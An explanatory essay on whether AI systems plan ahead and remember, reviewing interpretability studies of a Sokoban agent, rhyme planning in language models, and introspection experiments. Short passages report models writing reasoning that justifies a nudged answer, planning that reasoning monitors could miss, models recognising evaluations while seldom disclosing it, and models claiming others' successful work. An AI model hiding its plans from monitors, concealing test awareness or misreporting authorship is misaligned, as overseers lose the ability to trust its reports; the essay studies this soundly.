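People often have to decide how to treat an animal before researchers know what it remembers. Bausman and Halina quote the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in 1933 compared statistical tests to a court. In court, whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine.

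Suppose a zoo plans to return an elephant to an enclosure where it was once badly injured. The keepers think there is a 10% chance that the elephant would relive the injury there. Reliving it would cause 20 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2 units. Using another available enclosure would cause 1 unit of harm. The keepers should use the other enclosure, even though they think the elephant probably would not relive the injury. If that enclosure were so cramped that moving there would cause the elephant 5 units of harm, they should use the original one.

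The probability is 10% in both cases. The keepers have a good reason to act as if the elephant might relive its injury, but that is not a reason to believe that it would. A researcher could not cite their decision as evidence about elephant memory.

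## Planning or improvising in AI systems

Researchers can put an AI system in the same situation twice and change part of its internal activity the second time. This lets them test fairly directly whether the system represents a later action and whether that representation affects the system's current behaviour. One of the best understood cases is a program that plays a puzzle game.

### The Sokoban agent

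In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Playing well seems to require looking several moves ahead.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play a game on a grid. It learned only from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. A neural network is a set of connected units whose adjustable weights determine how it turns an input, such as a picture of the grid, into an output, such as a move. Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game's rules and a procedure for searching through possible moves, but this network had neither.

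The researchers took what they called a "behaviourist approach" and looked for three signs of planning in the network: coping with new layouts, learning from relatively little data and playing better with more time to think. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but did almost as well with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, its performance on harder levels improved by about 5%. In a replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training.

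A large collection of learned heuristics might produce the same signs. A network that avoids corners and favours certain patterns of walls and boxes could solve many levels without representing any later move. Extra time might help it too, because this network mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, and a wall on the far side of the grid may take several steps to affect its next move.

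Guez and colleagues questioned whether the difference matters, asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. But foresight requires a representation of the future, so whether a network has foresight depends on what happens inside it.

### Reading a route from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a network with the same design. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

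To find the plans, they used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers let the trained agent play 3,000 levels and recorded its activity. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for each square of the grid.
2. They looked at what the agent went on to do, and labelled each square at each moment with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels were up, down, left, right and never.
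3. They trained a probe to predict the label from the square's 32 numbers. For each label, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the label with the highest total.
4. They tested the probe on 1,000 new levels.

They trained other probes in the same way to predict the agent's own movements.

A probe can mislead if it computes the solution itself instead of reading it from the network's activity. These probes had only 160 weights each, so they could compute little on their own. Similar probes given the grid's layout instead of the network's activity did far worse.

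When the researchers combined the predictions for all the squares, they usually saw connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, an obvious route that would not work appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the paths came to match its later moves more closely, which helps to explain why extra time improves its play. However, the evidence that the network evaluates its routes came largely from selected examples.

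### Changing the route

The network might contain a readable route that has no effect on its moves. To check, Bush and colleagues used causal intervention, which means changing a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one.

They then changed the activity at certain squares. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers for a square and *w* is the probe's list of weights for a label, the new activity is

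g′ = g + w

Adding a label's weights w to g raises the probe's total for that label from w·g to w·g + w·w. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the agent was using this information, it should take the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random lists of numbers of similar size.

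| Layer | Agent takes long route: probe weights | Random numbers | Box takes long route: probe weights | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes worked, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied widely between random sets, whereas the probe weights worked consistently. Chettih's proposed experiment on chickadee barcodes follows the same logic.

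The agent therefore seems to have foresight in the sense used for animals. It represents particular pushes it has not yet made, and those representations affect its moves now. If it stored only a value for each action, as in Lind's model of tool saving, it would contain no route that researchers could read and redirect.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how such a network builds its plan. They could read the plan without a probe because the network has sets of units, which they call path channels, that each stand for movement in one direction. High activity in a "right" channel at a square means a box there will go right.

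When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network's weights extend a path a square or so at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. An obstacle produces negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing the last few steps and allowing another path to replace it. Finding this mechanism is better evidence that the network evaluates routes than watching one path replace another, because it shows how the network rejects a bad route.

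The earlier probes relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent choose a different move. They succeeded 20.7% of the time using a probe for its movements, and 53.2% of the time when they directly changed the path channels for its movements. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without identifying exactly what the network uses.

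Planning and learned value partly overlap here. The researchers point out that activity in a path channel resembles an estimate of how good it is to move in a particular direction from a particular square. But the network computes these estimates within a few steps on a level it has never seen, whereas an animal in Lind's model acquires such values only through repeated rewards.

### A rhyme chosen early or late

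The same question applies to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model can use when it writes later tokens.

Suppose a model is asked to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and it writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It may have kept "fright" available and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the second line (retrospective coding), or it may have selected "night" before it wrote "and" (prospective coding). A pigeon in a delayed matching task could also use either kind of coding.

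Researchers can train a probe to predict the final word from the hidden state at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. To find out whether the model uses this information, they can use a causal intervention called activation patching. In an example from Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, it works as follows:

1. Give the model a first line that ends in "fear" and save its hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the line break.
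2. Give it the same line ending in "fright".
3. When the model reaches the same layer and token, replace its hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the couplet and see whether it now rhymes with "fear".
5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

If the couplet now ends in "appear", the hidden state at that position can control the rhyme. If it still ends in "night", the rhyme comes from somewhere else, even if a probe could read it from that position.

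### The rabbit and the habit

The best-known experiment on rhyme planning used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

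The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea or word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like" through features that prepare for comparisons.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model ended the line with "habit" more often and changed the earlier words to suit it. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", this affected the final word only if they did it at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features as the model wrote lines for 25 other poems, and it ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, the line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" changed from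 "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence that the model can hold a particular word in advance and write towards it, but it does not show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also chose their published examples from cases where the method had worked.

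A different model completed the same couplet without any sign of planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word between the two. No feature met these conditions. Those that promoted "habit" had an effect only immediately before the model wrote it.

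The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which meant adding an instruction that contained the number 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was choosing the comma that would make room for this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the number. In other tasks it improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising within a task. Nainani and colleagues left some cases undecided, such as those where the later word already appeared in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

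### Twenty-three models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, wanted a simpler test that they could apply to many models. They used 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, as the adjustable weights of a language model are called. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

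Each average comes from the hidden states at the same layer and token position in 85 first lines with that rhyme. The researchers added *s* to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. For most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original had without steering. Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of forward planning, which they define as representing a later word in advance. But we would expect the same result if a model only looks back at the last word of the first line when it needs a rhyme. Changing the colour that a pigeon remembered seeing would likewise make it peck a different key, even if it had not prepared its choice.

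Better evidence comes from their test for backward planning, which means choosing earlier words to suit a later one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final word from many such couplets, so that the text no longer showed what the missing word should rhyme with, and asked the model to supply that word. If the words before the gap had been chosen to suit the rhyme, the model should still supply a rhyming word more often than expected by chance.

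In all the models, steering made the lines point to the new rhyme about as strongly as the original lines had pointed to the old one. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. They also found it in answers to questions. When they steered a model from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", it used "an" less and "a" more, even though it writes the article before the noun.

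### Words that prepare for other words

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. On their definition, a model plans only if it has a representation that causes it to write a particular later word and also causes it to write earlier words that allow that word to follow. They argue that being able to predict a later word from a model's activity does not show planning. For example, when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are predictable, but the model can work out each one when it gets there.

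For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" after "is". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not prepare for "Austin" by changing the word before it. By contrast, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" because of a word it has not yet written.

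The researchers tested this with Qwen-3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. It had features for the planned word, such as "accountant", and when the researchers switched these off, "an" became less likely. Where models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' strength by five made "an" much more likely. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because models choose "a" by default.

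Hanna and Ameisen report that models show similar planning when they choose between "is" and "are". Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to work out that the next number is 1 before it can correctly write "is". This is their reply to the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so has nothing to plan, since a model is unlikely to have learned "is 1" as a single word.

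In the couplets, by contrast, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the couplet's final word in models with 8 billion or 14 billion parameters, so these models met the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the final word from the line a model had written before the change and from the one it wrote afterwards. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme when writing the later line, it should have reached that rhyme more easily from that line. It succeeded about equally often from both.

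Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and did find backward planning, but the two results may not conflict, because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and all the steering, so any sign of the rhyme had to come from the words before the gap. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering, which may be strong enough to produce a rhyme after almost any line and so hide a small amount of preparation.

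A model may also prepare only the last few words. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues found that the components that carry the rhyme forward mattered mostly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that promoted a word such as "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Preparing a short phrase like this would help someone guess the missing word, but it involves much less planning than composing a whole line around its ending.

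### Readable but unused

Ma and Rui asked where models store information about the rhyme and whether they use it there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, training probes on 1,000 couplets and testing them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the final word much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

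The activation patching results conflict with the idea that all three large models choose their rhymes at the line break, which the probe results might suggest. The table shows how often the couplet switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the hidden states in every layer at one position.

| Model | Replaced at last word of first line | Replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
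| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing one layer at a time there made at most 63% of couplets take on the new rhyme. At around layer 30 of 62, replacing the last word stopped working and replacing the line break began to work, as if the model had moved the information from one to the other. Five components that copy information between tokens accounted for about 90% of the effect.

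At the line break, the other models contain information about the rhyme but do not seem to rely on it. They use the last word of the first line instead. The information may be there only because the network passes a lot forward, whether or not it will be needed. Someone with only the probe results would have wrongly concluded that all three models plan at the same place.

These results come from five pairs of prompts, so the rates are uncertain. The reported range for the peak of 0.63 is 0.48 to 0.78. The patching also does not show that Gemma-3-27B chooses a particular word at the line break. The hidden state there might represent only the sound that the final word must match, which would be a copied sample rather than a choice. The Claude experiment is better evidence that a model holds a particular word in advance.

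### One family, three verdicts

The Qwen models show how much the answer depends on the definition.

| Researchers | What they required | Verdict on Qwen couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the words before the rhyme point to it | Planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | One representation causes the rhyme and also causes earlier words that prepare for it | The first part in larger models, little of the second |
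| Ma and Rui | Replacing the hidden state at the line break changes the rhyme | No use of the rhyme information there |

All three verdicts could be correct. A model might attend to the last word of the first line, begin preparing a rhyme a few words before the end of the second, and never use the information at the line break. Whether this counts as planning depends on how early a model must select the rhyme, and how much of the line the rhyme must shape, to qualify.

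The researchers disagree about how general their findings are. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal, whereas Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire it task by task, starting with common and simple ones. The second view fits the results better, because Qwen-3 models prepare for the word "accountant" but do little to prepare for a rhyme, and Gemma-2-2B planned some parts of its programs and improvised others.

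### What will happen in a story

Stories allow a test of planning over longer stretches of text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 500 stories each. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and classified each one by whether it changed a character's mental state, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then trained probes to predict the types of later events from the writing model's activity at the end of an event.

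The probes did better than chance for at least four events ahead. But readers can often guess what will happen next in a story from the text so far, and the probes might have relied on the same information. To check this, Jung and colleagues trained similar classifiers on numerical summaries of that text. For the model OLMo, the score for the next event was 0.70 using the model's activity, 0.61 using the text and 0.47 using only how common each type of event was. Beyond the next event, the model's activity gave no clear advantage over the text in any of the four models, so the longer forecasts are weak evidence that a model has decided what will happen.

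The researchers also tried to change the stories by steering the models along directions found by the probes. In OLMo, strong steering produced more or fewer events that changed relationships, as intended, but made some stories worse. Steering did not work in Gemma, even though the probes had predicted the next event best in that model. The method may have been unsuitable for Gemma, so the failure does not prove that the model doesn't use the information. It does show again that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model depends on the information it detects.

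### Written and unwritten plans

These experiments concern plans that a model does not write down. Current frontier models also plan in written reasoning, where a reader can find the plan without a probe. There, the models can set out steps, notice a mistake and change the plan before they answer or act.

Written reasoning can still follow an unwritten plan. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated it. But models do not always have a detailed plan when they start to reason. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden states early in the reasoning sometimes roughly indicate the final answer. Predictions based on these states were less accurate than the answers models gave without written reasoning,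 so the models did not seem to have worked out the solution beforehand.

Planning that a model does not write down matters for safety because people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning could miss it. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning of this kind, but they looked inside models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the ability to plan grew with model size.

Training may matter as well as size. When a model learns to predict existing text, it receives the correct next word even if its own guess was wrong, so it loses little by failing to prepare. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning helps a model more when it is trained by reinforcement learning on its own output, because it has to continue from its own mistakes. The Sokoban agent had to do the same in training, since it could not move a box back out of a corner.

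## Memory and self-report in AI systems

A language model asked why it ended a line of verse with "night" may reply that it had the rhyme in mind from the start. This is a claim about the model's own past, like Jon's claim that he had taken the lift. The model may have drawn on information retained from writing the line, or it may have looked at the finished line and given the explanation a poet would usually give.

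### What a model could look back on

The information that training leaves in a model's weights is the closest match to semantic memory, because a model that knows the capital of France normally has no record of the documents it learned this from. *REMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for AI agents, describes such knowledge as unconnected to specific experiences. But people can learn a fact from hearing it once, while models usually need many mentions. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained on invented events learned the facts better from varied documents than from bare lists. Models also learn some passages word for word, which is more like knowing a poem by heart than knowing a fact.

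New training can make older knowledge hard to reach. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another. When it could no longer answer questions about an earlier fact, it usually gave the newest fact instead. The researchers also measured the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating the earlier fact. For forgotten facts taught by repeating one statement, about 69% of the increase from the original training remained, although someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the facts were gone. The model had kept a trace of each fact, but not of the occasion when it learned it.

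A model can also use text still in its context, such as earlier messages in the conversation. It draws on the hidden states it stored when it first processed the text, rather than re-reading the words. These states are the best candidate for remembering, because they can contain information that never appeared in the text, such as a rhyme the model was preparing. However, they normally last no longer than the conversation.

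An AI agent working on a long task may save notes outside the model and search them later. Reading such a note doesn't require recollecting the event it describes, just as K.C. could have read about the train derailment in a diary without recollecting it. An agent can also read another model's notes as easily as its own.

*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rates methods of these kinds on five features of episodic memory. The table gives the ratings for text in view, ordinary search over stored text, and further training of the weights.

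| Feature | Text in view | Stored text | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts a long time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Available for explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs only one exposure | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Concerns a particular event | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Keeps the event's context | Yes | No | No |

Text in view has the same ratings as human working memory, which holds information briefly, and further training has the same ratings as semantic memory. Newer systems are designed to add episodic memory. *REMem*, for example, is meant to let an agent reconstruct an event with its time, place and participants, much as the structure criterion requires of jays. All five features in the ratings concern what a memory contains and does, so a system could have them without conscious recollection.

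### The order of events in a novel

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models on *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Each model processed the whole novel, then was given two 50-word passages from it and had to identify which came first. For comparison, they recruited 97 members of an online reading community who had finished the book in the previous 30 days.

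People and models both did little better than guessing when the passages were close together, and both improved as the distance grew. The models were right at least 70% of the time when the passages were far apart.

A reader can sometimes work out the order from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test whether the models did this, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well on the shuffled text, so they were not mainly relying on the plot. They also can't have relied on a copy of the novel in their training data, because the shuffled versions were new.

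The researchers then found a record of time inside each model. It was in one attention head, a component that copies information between tokens. As the model read, the head's stored states varied along one direction according to how far into the text each passage was. When the passage appeared again in the question, the head brought this information back. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced the head's output *o* with

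o − (o·w)w

where *w* is a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the direction of the time code. This removes the time code and leaves the rest of the output alone. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15%, which left the models close to chance on average. Strengthening the code in the smaller model raised its accuracy by up to 9%.

These models store each item with a label for its position, as the rats that learned lists of odours may have done. Because the stored states do not change after the model computes them, the label is a timestamp, not an age code. A system can therefore judge the order of past events by comparing labels, without going back over the events in sequence.

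The comparison with people is uneven because the models had the novel in view throughout, while the readers had to remember it for up to a month. Tests of content have the same problem. *LMEB* (2026) describes EPBench, a set of synthetic events, each with a time, a place, participants and details. A model with the text in view can meet the what-where-when criterion by looking up the answer.

### A word put in the model's mouth

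Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models consult their earlier states when they answer questions about themselves. Anthropic had announced the results the previous October, in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The main experiment on memory went as follows:

1. Show Claude a sentence and ask what word comes to mind.
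2. Replace its reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. Do the same again, but add the pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's states while it processes the original sentence.

Lindsey found the pattern by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words.

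Without the added pattern, the models usually said that the word was an accident, but they more often said that they had meant it when the pattern was present. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the explanation because it was so odd.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the inserted reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. The transcript up to the model's answer was the same with or without the added pattern, so the change in the answer must have come from the model's stored states.

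It is less clear what those states represented. Lindsey suggests that they may include the model's earlier prediction of what it would say, something like an intention. But the pattern may have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable reply. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the pattern had not replaced the words, though it might have changed how the model interpreted them. If so, the model was reasoning like Jon, inferring what it must have done from what it would normally do.

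A system may discard a language model's stored states between replies and compute them again from the transcript. The state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the recomputed states are essentially the same. The model therefore still has earlier states to look back on, even if it generates each reply separately, as one reader of a LessWrong post about the experiment, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, thought models do.

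This also limits the information a model has about its own choices. Models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of picking "bread". Its later states will be the same whether it picks the word or an experimenter inserts it. The model can retain how likely it was to pick "bread", but it has no record of whether it did.

### Other models and other explanations

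Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B using naturally arising states. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as describing haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

When the researchers began the answer to the open request with "Haggis is", the model tended to report the interference. It stopped doing so when they replaced its stored states for the open request with its states for the haggis request. Across five topics, the probability of reporting interference was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. In all eight topics tested, the opposite swap could make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely.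 The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to use the earlier states only when it produces its report.

The swapped states may simply have represented the request as being about haggis, so that an answer about haggis suited it and one about pizza did not. This would not explain how the model detected the interference, because haggis also suits a request to think of a food. To detect it, the model must have had some information about which food it would have picked, but it could have stored this in advance or worked it out when asked.

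The model may instead have just noticed a surprising word. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by applying only the part of the swap that affected the model's representation of surprise and uncertainty. This did not change the report, while applying the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect an earlier change to its states. They added a concept, such as death or music, to its states while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking whether anyone had added one. The change barely affected the model's answer unless the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might detect it. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after a change and 0.8% without one.

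With the best prompt, the model identified several of the nine concepts, including programming almost every time, but it never identified cats or bread. The added concepts also changed its answers to some confusing, unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. These answers shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than the answers about the model's own states. The effect also depended on the model. The explanatory document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

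Lindsey had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an added concept. The model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this kind of test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Those models could notice that something was unusual without reliably identifying it, which is closer to familiarity than to recollection. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete words.

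### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

Researchers who study animals would learn a great deal if a jay could tell them what it remembered. Language models can produce reports of memories, but they learned to do so from people's descriptions of their own memories.

In a 2023 essay, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch made this point about feelings when discussing LaMDA, a Google language model that an engineer believed might be sentient. In a passage reproduced by YFile (2023), they argue that its training data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. We should therefore expect it to produce convincing descriptions whether or not it has feelings, and without any intention to deceive. This is the gaming problem. As Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* explains, a system may show signs of sentience because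 it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts this with research on animals, where an experimenter does not have to worry that a mouse knows everything humans find persuasive.

The same problem applies to memory. Novels, memoirs and letters are full of people recalling the past, so a model trained on them can describe a childhood summer it never had. If a model that remembers and one that doesn't are about equally likely to produce a vivid account, the account is little evidence of memory. A denial is no better evidence, since a model can learn to give that answer too. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned to say so in training and not because it examined itself.

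A model may also have learned from published articles about the spoon test or the scrub jays which answer counts as success and which controls experimenters use. Even a question that would be unexpected for a rat may have appeared in a model's training data. Researchers can avoid this by creating new material, as Pink and colleagues did when they shuffled the novel, though a model may still recognise the kind of test.

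Models may also detect that they are being tested, and they do not always disclose it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If a model recognises a test of self-knowledge, its answer may partly reflect what it has learned about how AI systems answer such tests.

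### Giving too little credit or too much

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) advise researchers to study AI systems the way animal psychologists have learned to study animals. They warn that tests made for people can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate what other systems can do.

Their example of too little credit concerns dogs and hidden objects. In early studies, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them. Similarly, language models make mistakes with large numbers partly because they process common groups of digits as single units, and they do much better when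 researchers reduce this problem. A test may also have hidden an ability in the Qwen model that barely reported changes to its states until it had an explanation.

Clever Hans and image classifiers are cited as examples of animals and AI systems being given too much credit. A classifier may name objects as accurately as a person, then fail when researchers change the picture in ways that people can't see, because it relies mostly on textures and other surface patterns.

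*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) encountered a similar problem when it asked models whether they had written earlier parts of a conversation. In simple questions about preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35% of inserted passages that opposed its usual preference, and never disowned its own text. Results from recordings of longer programming tasks were harder to interpret. Software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, which Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim work that had succeeded. These models were partly guessing who had written the text from its appearance and quality, not from any memory of writing it.

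Players with equal scores may also use different strategies. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who chooses whether to work while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. The researchers then fitted competing models of decision-making to the players' choices. In one, the player repeats choices that have been rewarded. Another, in which the player also considers how its choices will influence the employer, fitted the human players best. Researchers could compare explanations of memory in the same way, by fitting each one to a system's pattern of errors.

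### What is easier than with animals

An animal has only one first trial on a test, but a researcher can give a language model the same first trial a thousand times, because an ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights and each new one starts from the same point. The model therefore cannot learn from rewards in earlier trials, as the elephant Nammei may have done at the forked tube.

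Repetition also makes large comparisons possible. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 experiments on 50 models, with ten runs of every trial. On text experiments, the best model's average answers had an R² of 0.59 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. But repeated answers from one model varied little. A thousand runs of one model are more like testing one rat a thousand times than testing a thousand rats, so they provide little evidence about other models.

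Researchers who train a model themselves, or have its full training data, can also know exactly what it was trained on. They can control the experience of an animal raised in a laboratory, but they rarely record all of it. Asvin G. and Lindsey used versions of an open model, OLMo-3-32B, saved at successive stages of training. The version that had only been trained to predict text was not noticeably more certain about what came next in its own writing than in other models' writing. After training on examples of an assistant's replies, the model was more certain about its own writing. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the intermediate versions of most commercial models.

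The greatest advantage of studying models rather than animals is causal intervention. Researchers can change a model, return it to exactly its earlier state and try a different change, which they could not do with a chickadee even if they could activate one of its barcodes.

### What such findings are evidence of

Lindsey takes the experiments as evidence that models have some "functional introspective awareness", meaning that they can sometimes report their internal states accurately, and that the states themselves cause the reports. The report also can't depend on the model reading its own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that models meet this last condition. Failures were more common than successes, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest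 that training a model as an assistant moves it from simulating a character towards treating the character's words as its own actions.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detect added concepts best when acting as the assistant that later training taught them to be, and concluded that this training largely brings out the ability. But the same training also shapes how a model talks about itself, so it may improve the model's access to its states, its willingness to report them, or both.

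Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, are much more sceptical of claims that models think like people. They call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance the "ascription fallacy". Their main example is Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Because Centaur was trained to match people's decisions, it is unsurprising that it does, and many different mechanisms could have produced the match. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without this training could predict people's choices in one task about as well as Centaur if they could look up information about the task's structure.

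This objection is strong against inferring memory from a model's test scores or from its descriptions of remembering. It is weaker against experiments that change a model's answer by altering a stored state, because those test part of the mechanism, though they do not show that it works as human recollection does.

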